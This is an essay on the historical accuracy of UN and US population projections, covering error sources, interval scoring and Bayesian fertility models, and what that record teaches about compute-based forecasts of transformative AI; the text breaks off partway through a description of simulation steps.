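# What the Track Record of Population Projections Teaches About Compute-Based AI Forecasts

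## Two kinds of long-range forecast and what it means to check one

A population projection is an estimate of how many people will live in a country or the world at future dates, usually broken down by age and sex. Governments use these estimates to plan pensions and schools. The best-known projections come from the United Nations. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* is the twenty-eighth edition since 1951 and runs to the end of the century. Since 2014 the UN has also attached probabilities to its figures.

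A compute-based AI forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation, or "compute", a developer would need to train such a system and how soon a developer could have that much. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer.

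Demographers and compute-based AI forecasters both start from an estimate of the present, apply growth rates taken mostly from the past, and project decades ahead. Demographers can now check many of their past forecasts against censuses, country by country and decade by decade. But a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can be checked against one outcome at most, because its arrival is a single event.

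### Building a population projection

Demographers begin with a base population, the number of women and men at each age on a given date, and move it forward one year at a time. Death rates by age and sex determine how many people survive to be a year older. Birth rates by mother's age determine how many infants join at age zero. Net migration, arrivals less departures, adds or removes people at each age. Demographers call this the cohort-component method, a cohort being the people born in the same year. Behind it stands an accounting identity:

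P(t+n) = P(t) + B − D + NM

Here P(t) is the population at the start of an interval of n years, and B, D and NM are the births, deaths and net migration during it.

The identity holds whatever happens, so only the rates need forecasting. For each country, the UN Population Division projects life expectancy, net migration and the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through the current birth rates at every age. It does this with statistical models, including a Bayesian model of fertility, then draws 2,000 possible futures per country and reports the ranges that hold the middle 80% and 95% of them. These ranges are prediction intervals, meaning that the forecaster gives each one a stated probability of containing the outcome.

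Part of a population forecast is already in the base population, since everyone who will be 40 in 2050 has already been born. *Bayesian demography 250 years after Bayes* (Bijak and Bryant, 2016) points out that this makes populations easier to predict than most things social scientists study, especially over short periods.

### Building a compute-based AI forecast

Effective training compute grows because developers spend more money, chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. Spending times FLOP per dollar gives physical FLOP, the number of operations the machines carry out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) defines algorithmic progress as the factor that scales training compute to "effective compute". If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same physical FLOP gives ten times the effective compute.

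Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the whole forecast into one inequality. Transformative AI becomes achievable in year t when

A × I × F > T

where A is the algorithmic multiplier, I the dollars invested in the largest training run, F the FLOP per dollar, and T the required amount. For 2023 Epoch AI put I at about $61 million and F at about 4 × 10^17, which multiply to roughly 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. Growth in spending and in algorithms slows as each nears a ceiling. No training run, for example, may cost more than a certain share of world output, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%.

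T is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI derived it from a scaling law, an empirical formula that links a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. It used the law to estimate how much training a model would need before an expert judge had to read thousands of words to tell its output from a human expert's. Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors report, from 2020, based the required amount on estimates of the computation done by brains or by evolution. Both approaches separate how much compute the system needs from when someone can afford it, as Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's report shows.

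Because these numbers are uncertain, the forecaster runs the calculation many times, drawing new growth rates and a new T each time. The probability of transformative AI by 2040, for example, is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed T by 2040.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong in its starting value, its parameters or its structure. The distinction matters because published intervals often account for only some of these errors.

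Demographers call an error in the starting value a jump-off error. Alho (1992), in *The Contribution of Different Sources of Error*, traced it to imperfect censuses, mistakes in registering births, deaths and migration, and people recorded in the wrong category. For the United States, he used a 95% interval of about 0.65% on either side of the census figure. Death rates are so steady that this small error can outweigh every other error in a forecast of today's adults a year or two ahead. But fertility is less steady. Alho took its yearly random change to be 5% to 10%, and the changes accumulate, so even 5% a year implies a standard deviation of about 16% after ten years. The UN's 2,000 simulated futures leave out uncertainty about the baseline population.

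AI forecasters have no census to start from. To chart OpenAI's compute over time, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* converts dollars into FLOP, a step that "involves guesswork" about which chips the company used, how heavily and at what price. Epoch AI based its $61 million figure on a tentative guess at the training cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. But errors in the starting figure are probably not the main worry for arrival dates. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold error moves the arrival date by only six months.

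Parameter error means that the form of the model is right but a number in it is wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of past algorithmic progress, for example, came from computer vision, where the central figure was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% range from 0.244 to 0.775, or about 1.75-fold to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI then multiplied this by a factor, taken from a poll of its own staff, for the difference between vision and potentially transformative systems. Random draws can represent this kind of uncertainty, provided the ranges reflect the real uncertainty.

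Structural error is harder to represent because it lies in assumptions that every simulated run shares. A demographer may assume that very low fertility eventually recovers. A compute-based forecaster assumes that enough effective compute is sufficient for transformative AI. If a shortage of data or real-world testing limits progress instead, no choice of growth rates will correct the forecast, and its interval will be too narrow by an unknown amount. *Dealing with uncertainty*, a paper from Statistics Netherlands, warns that trends may change direction, relationships may change form, and variables outside the model may matter. It finds no unambiguous, objective way to measure the resulting uncertainty, so forecasters must rely on judgement. An 80% interval is therefore conditional on the structure being right, except for any extra width the forecaster has added by judgement.

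### Three kinds of test

The easiest test is to see how closely the model reproduces the data its builder used to set its parameters. Although a poor fit is a bad sign, a good fit shows little, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any historical data.

In a held-out test, the forecaster fits the model to data up to some past date and checks its forecasts against later data that already exist. *Population and fertility by age and sex for 195 countries and territories* used a closely related procedure to set its uncertainty ranges. It withheld data, estimated the populations anyway, and measured how the error varied with the number of years to the nearest census. A researcher can run hundreds of tests like these in an afternoon. But someone who builds a model in 2020 and "forecasts" from 1990 knows how those thirty years went and is unlikely to pick a structure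 that fails on them, so the held-out data test the model's parameters much more strictly than its structure.

After-the-fact evaluation means scoring a forecast that was published before the outcome was known. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, says a population forecast can be evaluated this way only after about 10 to 20 years. He found four earlier papers that applied interval scores to demographic forecasts, but all of them used held-out data, and he knew of no after-the-fact evaluation of a probabilistic demographic forecast before his own.

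This kind of test also needs a vintage, a dated edition of the forecast that nobody has altered since. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Epoch AI changed the source of its figure for algorithmic progress, its range for investment growth, and the way it normalised the distribution of arrival years. These were reasonable corrections, and Epoch AI logged them openly, but each one produced a different forecast, so anyone scoring the forecast has to choose the version from a particular date.

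An old objection to scoring projections is that they are conditional, since they state what the population will be if fertility and migration follow assumed paths. Taken literally, such a statement can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* accepts this but argues that users treat projections as unconditional forecasts anyway, so it is reasonable to ask how close they came. Epoch AI attached a similar condition to its model, whose output it did not want readers to take as its authors' all-things-considered view. The same reply seems fair there.

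### Scoring an interval

Once the outcomes are in, the obvious way to check a batch of 80% intervals is to measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. The intervals pass if coverage is near 80%.

Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, though. A forecaster asked for 80% intervals on ten questions could get exactly 80% coverage while knowing nothing, by giving absurdly wide intervals for eight and absurdly narrow ones for the other two. The problem is worse with only one outcome, because one very wide interval is almost sure to contain it. On its default settings, Epoch AI's model put the 10th percentile for the arrival of transformative AI at 2025 and the 90th at 2084, an 80% interval 59 years wide. That width may well reflect real uncertainty, but arrivals in 2030 and 2080 would both count as hits, so a hit would be very weak evidence that the model is good.

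The count can also mislead when outcomes move together. Keilman gives the example of population forecasts for 56 African countries. Fertility, mortality and migration are correlated across a region, so 56 results provide less information than 56 independent ones, and a coverage of 70% or 90% might result from one shared surprise.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, split the problem into two properties. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it depends on the forecasts and the outcomes together. Sharpness is how narrow the forecasts are, whatever the outcome. Their rule is to prefer the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. (The word "calibration" has a second use that causes confusion. The UN Population Division's glossary applies it to adjusting a model until it matches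 observed data, which is closer to what fit to known data measures.)

A simulation in their paper shows why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 trials, the computer draws a "current state" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that state, again with variance 1. One forecaster sees the state and uses it to forecast the outcome. Another ignores it and always issues the long-run average distribution, with variance 2. Both are calibrated in the usual sense, and their 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. But the informed forecaster's intervals are about 2.6 units wide and the other's about 3.6, and anyone who had to act on a forecast would want the narrower intervals.

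The interval score combines the two properties in one number. For a central interval from l to u with miss probability a (0.2 for an 80% interval), the score is

(u − l) + (2/a) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The second term is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better, and over many forecasts one takes the average.

In an invented example, two demographers each publish an 80% interval for a country's total fertility rate. Forecaster A gives 1.0 to 1.6, forecaster B gives 0.6 to 1.8, and the outcome is 0.8. With a = 0.2, the penalty is 2/0.2 = 10 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

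| Forecaster | Interval | Width | Miss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| B | 0.6 to 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

B's wider interval scores better. Had the outcome been 1.3, A would have scored 0.6 against B's 1.2 (lower is better), so the score does reward a narrow interval that contains the outcome. A narrow interval can even score better after a near miss. At an outcome of 0.95, A's interval misses, but A still scores 1.1 against B's 1.2.

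The factor 2/a gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they believe in. Suppose A raises the lower end of the interval by a tiny amount d. The width shrinks by d, which improves the score, but the expected penalty rises by (2/a) × d × the probability that the outcome lies below the interval. The gain and the loss balance when that probability is a/2, which is 10% for an 80% interval. So a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an interval that they believe leaves a 10% chance on each side.

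The score is meaningful only in comparison with another forecast of the same thing, and it ignores where inside the interval the outcome fell. It also depends on the unit, so Keilman divided his scores by expected population before comparing France with Norway. Otherwise Norway's smaller population would have given it the better score regardless of forecast quality. Compute grows by powers of ten, so a compute forecast needs its own adjustment, most naturally a logarithmic scale. Without one, a tenfold overestimate in a late year would outweigh all the other errors in the record. A single result is also weak evidence, because even a well-calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five, and A's miss may be one of those.

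## Demographers score their own past forecasts, 1950s to 2000

### Projections without probabilities

For decades the UN published a medium variant as its main projection for each country, along with a high and a low variant. It assumed that women would have more children in the high variant and fewer in the low one, but used the same mortality assumptions in all three and usually the same migration assumptions. Readers took the medium variant as the forecast and the gap between the other two as a margin of error, but until 2014 the UN attached no probability to that gap.

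Unless forecasters state the probability that the outcome will fall between their low and high variants, nobody can say afterwards whether the variants were right. In an example from Keilman, official forecasters put the population of France in 2070 at 76.5 million, with low and high variants of 66.1 and 87.6 million. A reader cannot tell whether the chance of ending up between them is 30%, 60% or 90%, and if the population turns out to be 90 million, the forecasters can fairly say they never ruled it out. Scoring many countries at once does not solve the problem. If 60% of countries ended up between their variants, coverage would be perfect for a 60% interval but far too low for a 95% one, and the UN had not specified a probability.

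In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), the demographer Nathan Keyfitz argued that high and low variants add little to the medium one unless users know whether the chance that the actual population falls between them is 50% or 99.9%. He also rejected the claim that projections only show what follows from their assumptions, because demographers often stated those assumptions too loosely for readers to reproduce the calculations.

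Keyfitz wrote in 1981 that demographers are no more to blame for misjudging the population 20 years ahead than geologists are for failing to announce an earthquake, but that they are responsible for warning the public "what the error of our estimates is likely to be". *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) opens with this passage, his best-known on the subject. On Keyfitz's view, forecasters need not be right, but they must know how wrong forecasts like theirs usually are. The most direct way to learn that is to check old forecasts against what happened. He did so for 1,000 forecasts and saw "ample room for improvement".

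### Errors that arrive together

To compare forecasts of different lengths, for places of different sizes, Stoto (1983), in *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, reduced each one to its average yearly growth rate. If a population goes from P(0) to P(T) in T years, that rate is

r = ln(P(T) / P(0)) / T

and his error measure is the projected rate minus the true one, in percentage points a year:

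Δr = 100 × (r projected − r true)

He calculated the projected growth rate from the forecaster's own starting population and the actual rate from the corrected one. This removes most of the effect of a bad census, so Δr measures the error in the growth assumptions.

Stoto began with 21 US Census Bureau projections that started between 1945 and 1970 and had target years up to 1975. Those from 1945 were too low by an average of 0.96 points a year, a huge miss for a population growing at 1% to 1.5%. Those from 1950 were 0.12 too low, those from 1955 were 0.20 too high, and those from 1960 onwards were 0.32 too high. The forecasters of 1945 and 1950 did not see the baby boom coming, and their successors did not see it ending. The starting year accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the errors, while the length of the projection made no detectable difference. So the 21 scores really record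 five or six mistakes, each repeated in every projection from the same year. (Stoto calls these shared mistakes jump-off errors, although they are errors in assumed growth and not in the starting population.)

Five or six errors are too few to show the typical size of such errors, so Stoto turned to UN projections for 24 world regions, starting in 1950, 1955, 1960 and 1965. The median error was close to zero in developed regions and −0.27 points a year in developing regions, where the worst error was −1.55. The UN badly underestimated growth in developing regions at first, but less so in later editions.

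Stoto then tested a naive baseline that assumed each region would grow at the same rate over the next five or ten years as it had over the last five or ten. Its errors had a standard deviation of 0.19 points over five years and 0.32 over ten, against about 0.28 for the UN's projections of developed regions and more for developing ones. He concluded that this simple rule did slightly better than the full demographic method for short-range totals. But the rule doesn't project age groups, which school and pension planners need.

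### The true population keeps changing

Demographers score past forecasts against population estimates that they keep revising. Between 1951 and 1996 the UN changed its estimate of the world's 1950 population seventeen times, raising it thirteen times. China's 1953 census led it to add about 100 million people. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where officials had expected 123 million. A forecast can therefore look wrong partly because its makers had worse data than the people scoring it.

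Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared UN forecasts made between 1951 and 1988 with the UN's 1994 estimates for 1950 to 1990. He separated errors in the starting data from errors in the assumptions by following each group of people as it aged. If the UN had overestimated the number of people aged 35 to 39 in 1950 by 5%, he subtracted 5 percentage points from the error for ages 40 to 44 in 1955 and ages 45 to 49 in 1960. The remaining error came from the assumed deaths and migration. This method treats the two kinds of error as independent, but Keilman admits they sometimes aren't. For example, when the UN raised its population figure for China, it also lowered the death rates it assumed.

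Most of the remaining errors were in the same direction. Every forecast of the world's death rate in his sample was too high, and so were most forecasts of the birth rate. As a result, projections for Europe and Northern America had too many children and too few old people. According to the National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, the UN's 15-year projections for the two regions together overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people aged 80 and over by 12%. For ages 15 to 64, the errors in major regions stayed within about 2%.

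Later UN projections were not always more accurate. World life expectancy in 1985–90 was 63.0 years. The projection from 1965 was 62.5, but those from 1970, 1975 and 1980 were all between 60.4 and 61.1. The 1988 edition was still 1.5 years too low, and in 1990 the UN overcorrected, with a figure 0.9 years too high.

### How far off the projections were

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, contains the largest scoring of this period. It compares nine forecasts, made by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau between 1972 and 1994, with the UN's 1998 estimates for up to 219 countries. The table gives the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. The third column shows the country errors after the panel corrected the starting population, and the fourth shows a naive baseline in which each country keeps growing as it did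 over the previous five years.

| Years ahead | Country error | With starting population corrected | Constant growth rate | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 3.3% |

The third and fourth columns are the fair comparison, because the baseline also starts from the corrected population. Five years ahead, the demographers barely beat it, which fits Stoto's result. Thirty years ahead, their error is about a third smaller. The baseline has an advantage because it uses the UN's 1998 estimates of past growth rates, which were better than those available to forecasters in 1973. The demographic method therefore showed skill mostly at long range, where birth rates have had time to change.

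Errors in projected population grow with lead time even if the error in the annual growth rate stays constant. A growth rate that is 0.3 percentage points too high makes the population 1.5% too large after five years and about 9% too large after thirty. Keilman measured each five-year period separately and found that the growth-rate error also increases. For the world, it averaged 0.13 points in the first five years of a projection and 0.31 points in years 15 to 20. Stoto and Keyfitz had found little increase, but they averaged growth over the whole projection, so the smaller errors in the early years obscured the increase.

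Forecasts clearly improved early on, when the UN's growth-rate errors fell by about a third between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. After the 1970s, the panel found only small improvements at equal lead times. The country error for the year 2000 fell from 18% in a 1972 forecast to 4% in a 1994 forecast mainly because the later forecast was made closer to 2000.

Accuracy depended on a country's size and region. In 20-year projections, the average error was 19% for countries with under a million people and 4% for those with 100 million or more. Forecasters take more care over big countries, and a sudden movement of 50,000 people changes India's population by a much smaller percentage than an island state's. Errors were smallest for industrial countries and largest for the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year projections were off by almost 25% on average, partly because nobody had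 predicted the flows of workers to the oil states.

The panel also looked at "demographic quakes", jumps or drops of at least 2.5 percentage points in a country's yearly growth rate from one five-year period to the next. About two dozen countries had one between 1970 and 2000, among them Kuwait, Liberia and Lebanon. Forecast errors for these countries were two to three times as large as for others. But leaving them out lowers the overall average error by only one or two points, so wars and invasions do not explain most of the error.

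### Where the errors came from

The National Research Council regressed each country's population error on its errors in starting population, fertility, life expectancy and net migration, then dropped each of the four in turn to see how much of the variance it explained. Starting population accounted for 55% of the variance in five-year projections but only 12% in projections of 25 and 30 years. Fertility's share rose from 4% at five years to 27% at thirty. Life expectancy's share never exceeded 6%, and migration's was between 25% and 32% in projections of ten years or more.

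Better censuses would therefore have helped short projections a lot and long ones only a little. But the assumed rates were often wrong from the start. About half of the error that the panel could explain in projected fertility and life expectancy came from forecasters misjudging the current level and carrying that mistake forward.

Forecasters got the direction of net migration wrong in 38% of cases, expecting people to move into a country they were leaving, or the reverse. The error did not increase with lead time, which would make sense if migration changes in sudden jumps that are as hard to predict two years ahead as twenty.

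### Why the world total looks so good

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compares UN projections published since 1968 with more recent estimates of the world's population. None was off by more than 5%, and most were within 1% to 2%, which is close to the limit of what anyone can measure. Even for 2023, the UN and the US Census Bureau disagree by 0.8% about the world's population. The National Academies found a slightly larger error, with the 1968 edition 7% too high for 2000, but they used an older estimate of the 2000 population. The UN's first two world projections, from the early 1950s, were much too low, partly because they left out 100 million people in China. By 1958 the UN had counted them, and its projection of 6.28 billion for 2000 was only 3.6% above the 1998 estimate.

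Averaged over the nine forecasts, country errors were many times larger than this. The world error is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel when countries are added together. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people, and a forecaster projected 110 million for one and 92 million for the other. The country errors are 10% and 8%, but the projected total is 202 million against 200 million, an error of 1%. Migration errors should cancel completely, because everyone who leaves one country arrives in another. World totals also depend mostly on the big countries, which forecasters project best.

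Country errors cancel less in the total when countries share the same surprises. The National Research Council tracked the share of country error that remains in the total, which is near zero if errors are random and one if they are all in the same direction. In the example above it is 2 million out of 18 million, or 11%. This share rose for the target years 1990, 1995 and 2000, even though the average country error did not consistently rise. Around 1990, fertility began to fall faster than forecasters expected in several large countries at once, with China, Bangladesh, India and Russia accounting for almost two-thirds of the decline. Every UN projection for the year 2000 made since 1958 was too high, by 2.8% on average.

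A good record for the world total is thus partly luck and only weak evidence about the accuracy of projections for any single country. The sample is also small, because every edition since the 1950s projected the same world and successive editions shared many assumptions.

### Building an interval from past errors

The UN's variants performed badly as margins of error for single countries. A 2010 study in the *Journal of Population Research* compared the UN's 1995 projections for 212 countries with their 2005 populations and found that only about 20% of countries ended up between the low and high variants. The ranges were too narrow because, over ten years, variants that differ only in fertility differ only in the number of children under ten. In the UN's 1998 edition, the high variant for the world was just 1.3% above the medium one after ten years, while the average country error over ten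 years was about 7%.

The same study proposed intervals whose width comes from the errors themselves. In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. Collect old projections that all looked the same distance ahead, and divide each outcome by its medium projection.
2. Turn every ratio below 1 upside down. A country that reached 0.8 of its projection gives 1.25, and so does one that reached 1.25 times its projection. The result is the smallest factor that would have caught the outcome.
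3. Rank these factors and take the value, k, that 95% of the countries do not exceed. With 212 countries, about 201 lie at or below it.
4. For a new medium projection N, the 95% interval runs from N/k to k × N.

Because small countries are harder to forecast, the study let k vary with the starting population, from 1.11 for a country of about a billion people to 1.45 for one of about 100,000. A medium projection of 1.2 billion for a very large country gives an interval of 1.08 to 1.33 billion. A medium projection of 110,000 for an island gives about 76,000 to 160,000. Dividing and multiplying by k, instead of subtracting and adding a fixed amount, keeps the lower end above zero and treats a projection of double the actual population as an error of the same size as a projection of half of it. The method requires only a record of old forecasts and their outcomes, with no theory of births and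 deaths, so in principle it could work for other subjects, including AI.

Stoto had done much the same with growth rates in 1983. He assumed that Δr, the error in the projected growth rate, had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points a year, and he set a 95% interval two standard deviations either side of the projected rate. Over 25 years, that interval runs from about 14% below the projected population to 16% above it. For the US population in 2000, projected from 1975, it was 224 to 302 million. His two-thirds interval, 241 to 280 million, nearly matched the range between the Census Bureau's low and high variants, so he had in effect assigned a probability to a range that the Bureau had given without one. The US data alone suggested a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which would have made the intervals nearly twice as wide.

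The 1980 census counted 226.5 million people, above the Bureau's high variant of 224.1 million but inside Stoto's 95% interval. The 2000 census counted about 281 million, just outside the two-thirds interval and well inside the 95% one. These are two points on one country's path, so they show little more than that the intervals were not absurd.

An interval for the world also depends on the correlation between countries' errors. The National Research Council estimated it from UN forecasts starting between 1970 and 1990, and found an average of 0.15 within regions and 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It then simulated populations to 2050. For Western and Middle Africa, the UN's high variant was 16% above the medium, but the upper end of the Council's 95% interval was 55% above. For the world, the two were close, at 17% for the UN and 14% for the Council, because two mistakes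 by the UN happened to offset each other. Its ranges were too narrow for most developing countries, but it calculated its world range by adding up every country's high variant, which assumes that all countries miss in the same direction.

### Do future errors resemble past ones?

All these intervals assume that future errors will be about as large as past ones. Some evidence supports this. Stoto found that for developed regions the spread of errors hardly changed across his four starting years, and the panel found that error at a given lead time stayed much the same from the 1970s to the 1990s, despite better data and computers.

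The case against basing intervals on past errors is that a few decades may not be typical. A 1994 US forecast by Lee and Tuljapurkar, based on data from across the twentieth century, had a 95% interval whose upper end was 37% above the central figure after 50 years. Using only the UN's errors since 1970, the panel got about 15%. Those years had been unusually calm for the United States, so an interval based on them would have been much too narrow if something like the baby boom had happened again. Errors can also shrink. The UN's large bias for developing regions in 1950 had nearly disappeared by 1965, so intervals based on the early record would have been too wide.

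The study chose the values of k that gave 95% coverage for 1995 to 2005, so their coverage in that decade doesn't show how well they will work in the next. All 212 errors also come from those ten years, so the same surprises may have affected many of them, as happened with Stoto's projections from 1945.

Keilman thought that reusing old errors might look too cautious, since the data had improved and the steep fall in rich countries' birth rates seemed unlikely to happen again. He still advised keeping the old errors in mind, because official projections assume steady social and economic development, while the record includes events like the fall in life expectancy in Eastern Europe. The panel let readers who thought forecasting had become easier take 15% as the 95% limit on the error in a 50-year world projection, and those who thought it had become harder take 20%.

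## Probabilistic population models and their held-out tests, 1990s to 2014

### Three sources of probability

In the 1990s and 2000s demographers attached probabilities to population forecasts in three ways. Some continued to use the errors of past forecasts, as Keyfitz and Stoto had done. Others fitted statistical models to a country's past birth and death rates, and others asked experts how far future rates might differ from the central forecast.

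Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known statistical model in 1992, for death rates in the United States. They wrote the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

Here a(x) is the average log death rate at age x, k(t) is an index of mortality for the whole population in year t, and b(x) is how strongly the rate at age x responds to that index. Only k changes over time, so a forecaster projects one number a year instead of about a hundred. Lee and Carter let k fall at its average past pace, with a random step each year, and took their intervals from the spread of possible paths. In 1994 Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar added a similar model of fertility. Together the two models gave the US forecast whose upper limit was 37% above the central figure after 50 years.

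Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov relied on experts instead. They worked with the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which began making projections for 13 world regions in 1994 and followed them with three rounds of probabilistic projections (Lutz and Samir 2010, *Global population projections*). Experts proposed ranges for future fertility, mortality and migration, and the team simulated populations from those ranges. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) criticize this method in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* because its intervals depend on the experts' ability to state probabilities, which may or may not be accurate.

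None of these methods suited the UN, which needed one method for every country. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, point out that demographers had developed them mainly for countries where fertility was already low and fluctuated around a fairly stable level. That does not describe Mozambique, where fertility is 5.1 children per woman and falling.

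In 2004, on Tuljapurkar's recommendation, Thomas Buettner of the UN Population Division contacted Adrian Raftery, a University of Washington statistician who had worked on probabilistic models of bowhead whale populations. In the interview *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024), Raftery summed up the recommendation as "he's done it for whales, perhaps he could do it for humans".

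### A curve for the fall in fertility

The model that Raftery's group built with the UN divides a country's fertility history into three phases. In Phase I, fertility is high and either stable or rising. In Phase II, the fertility transition, it falls to or below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman, at which each generation just replaces itself. In Phase III, fertility is low and, by assumption, recovers somewhat. The model covers only Phases II and III because every country had left Phase I by the time the group did its work.

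Demographers disagree about why fertility falls. Their explanations include economic development, lower child mortality, contraception programmes and changing ideas about family size. Alkema and colleagues took no side and used only the regular shape of the decline, which starts slowly, speeds up and slows down again. They considered adding predictors such as economic growth but judged these harder to forecast than fertility.

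Time moves in five-year periods. During Phase II,

f(c,t+1) = f(c,t) − g(f(c,t)) + ε(c,t)

where f(c,t) is the total fertility rate of country c in period t, g is the expected fall over the next five years, and ε(c,t) is a random shock. The shocks average zero except in the period when the decline begins. They are largest when fertility is around 4 or 5, and smaller in recent decades than in earlier ones.

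The expected fall is the difference between two S-shaped (logistic) curves, so demographers call it a double-logistic function:

g(f) = d / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ3) × (f − Δ4 − Δ3/2))) − d / (1 + exp(−(2 ln 9 / Δ1) × (f − U + Δ1/2)))

Each country has its own values for the symbols on the right:

- d is the largest fall that could happen in five years.
- U is the fertility rate at which the decline begins, and equals Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4.
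- Δ1 is the stretch of fertility over which the fall speeds up from about a tenth of d to more than 0.8 of it.
- Δ2 is the stretch over which it stays near full speed.
- Δ3 is the stretch over which it slows to a tenth of d again.
- Δ4 is the fertility rate at which it has slowed that far.

The factor 2 ln 9 makes each curve run from 10% to 90% of its height across its own stretch. For an invented country with d = 1, U = 7, Δ1 = 1.5, Δ2 = 2, Δ3 = 2 and Δ4 = 1.5, the formula gives these falls:

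| Fertility rate now | Expected fall over five years |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.10 |
| 5.5 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 |
| 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 |

The peak pace of fertility decline, d, differs a lot between countries. It was about one child per woman per five years in Thailand and about 0.4 in India. Before the new model, UN analysts chose one of three preset curves for each country, and none of them fit Mozambique well.

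### Pooling information across countries

The curve has five unknowns, and no country had more than 11 observed five-year falls to estimate them from. A country that had only just begun its decline had two or three, which provide almost no information about how fast the decline will go later.

The group's answer was a Bayesian hierarchical model. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and updates it with data. In a hierarchical model, the starting distribution for each country comes from all the countries together. For the maximum pace d, Alkema and colleagues first rescaled the parameter so that it must lie between 0.25 and 2.5 children:

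d*(c) = ln((d(c) − 0.25) / (2.5 − d(c)))

They then assumed that every country's d* comes from one worldwide normal distribution, with mean χ and variance ψ² estimated from the data. The other parameters have worldwide distributions of the same kind. The upper limit of 2.5 is slightly above the fastest fall on record, about two children in five years, in China.

In effect, each country's estimate is a weighted average of the world pattern and its own history, with more weight on its own history when it has more data. For Mozambique, which has little data, the 95% interval for the peak pace ran from about 0.3 to 0.8 children per five years. This uncertainty carries into the forecast, where the 80% interval for fertility in 2045–2050 was 1.6 children wide for Mozambique and 0.5 for Italy.

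Pooling works only if countries are similar enough for data from one to improve estimates for another. Alkema and colleagues decided against a regional level between the country and the world because neighbours can differ sharply. For example, fertility fell fast in Zimbabwe but slowly in Mozambique. The drawback of this choice appears later, when forecast errors turn out to be correlated between neighbouring countries.

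### After the decline

Phase III begins, by the group's definition, once fertility has risen for two five-year periods in a row while staying below 2 children. From then on a different equation applies:

f(c,t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(c,t) − μ) + e(c,t)

Here μ is the long-run level to which fertility tends, ρ is the share of the gap between current fertility and μ that remains after five years, and e(c,t) is a random shock with standard deviation s. This is a first-order autoregressive model, a type Lee and Tuljapurkar had already used for fertility. Alkema and colleagues fixed μ at 2.1 and estimated ρ at 0.906 and s at 0.09 from 52 observed changes in 20 countries.

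With these numbers, fertility recovers slowly, taking about 35 years to close half the gap to 2.1. Italy's fertility rate was 1.38 in 2005–2010, 0.72 below 2.1. Eight five-year periods later, the expected gap is 0.72 × 0.906^8, or about 0.33, so the forecast for 2045–2050 is about 1.77. The forecast for 2095–2100 is about 1.98. The full simulation gave medians of 1.76 and 1.97 for these two periods.

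In the distant future the forecast for every country settles into the same interval:

μ ± z × s / √(1 − ρ²)

where z is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. With the estimated values, the 95% interval runs from 1.68 to 2.52 children. A country whose fertility stays at 1.2 for good has practically no chance in this model.

The definition of Phase III also affects the estimate. A country joins the sample only after its fertility has risen twice, so the data on how fertility changes after reaching a low level come only from countries where it recovered. A country whose fertility fell to 1.2 and stayed there would be excluded.

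### From fertility rates to populations

The group built a similar model for life expectancy. Women's life expectancy changes each period by an expected gain plus a random shock. The expected gain depends on the current level, again through a double-logistic curve with pooled parameters. Men's life expectancy comes from a separate model of the gap between the sexes. The long-run gain can't exceed 1.15 years per five years, a limit taken from the steady rise of the world's highest national life expectancy over 170 years.

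Raftery and colleagues then simulated each country 2,000 times. One simulated future takes these steps:

1. Draw one set of values for the country's curves from the distributions that the data support.
2. Starting from current fertility, subtract the expected fall and add a random shock, period by period. Switch to the Phase III equation once fertility is low enough and has risen. The switch comes at different dates in different simulations.
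3. Do the same for life expectancy.
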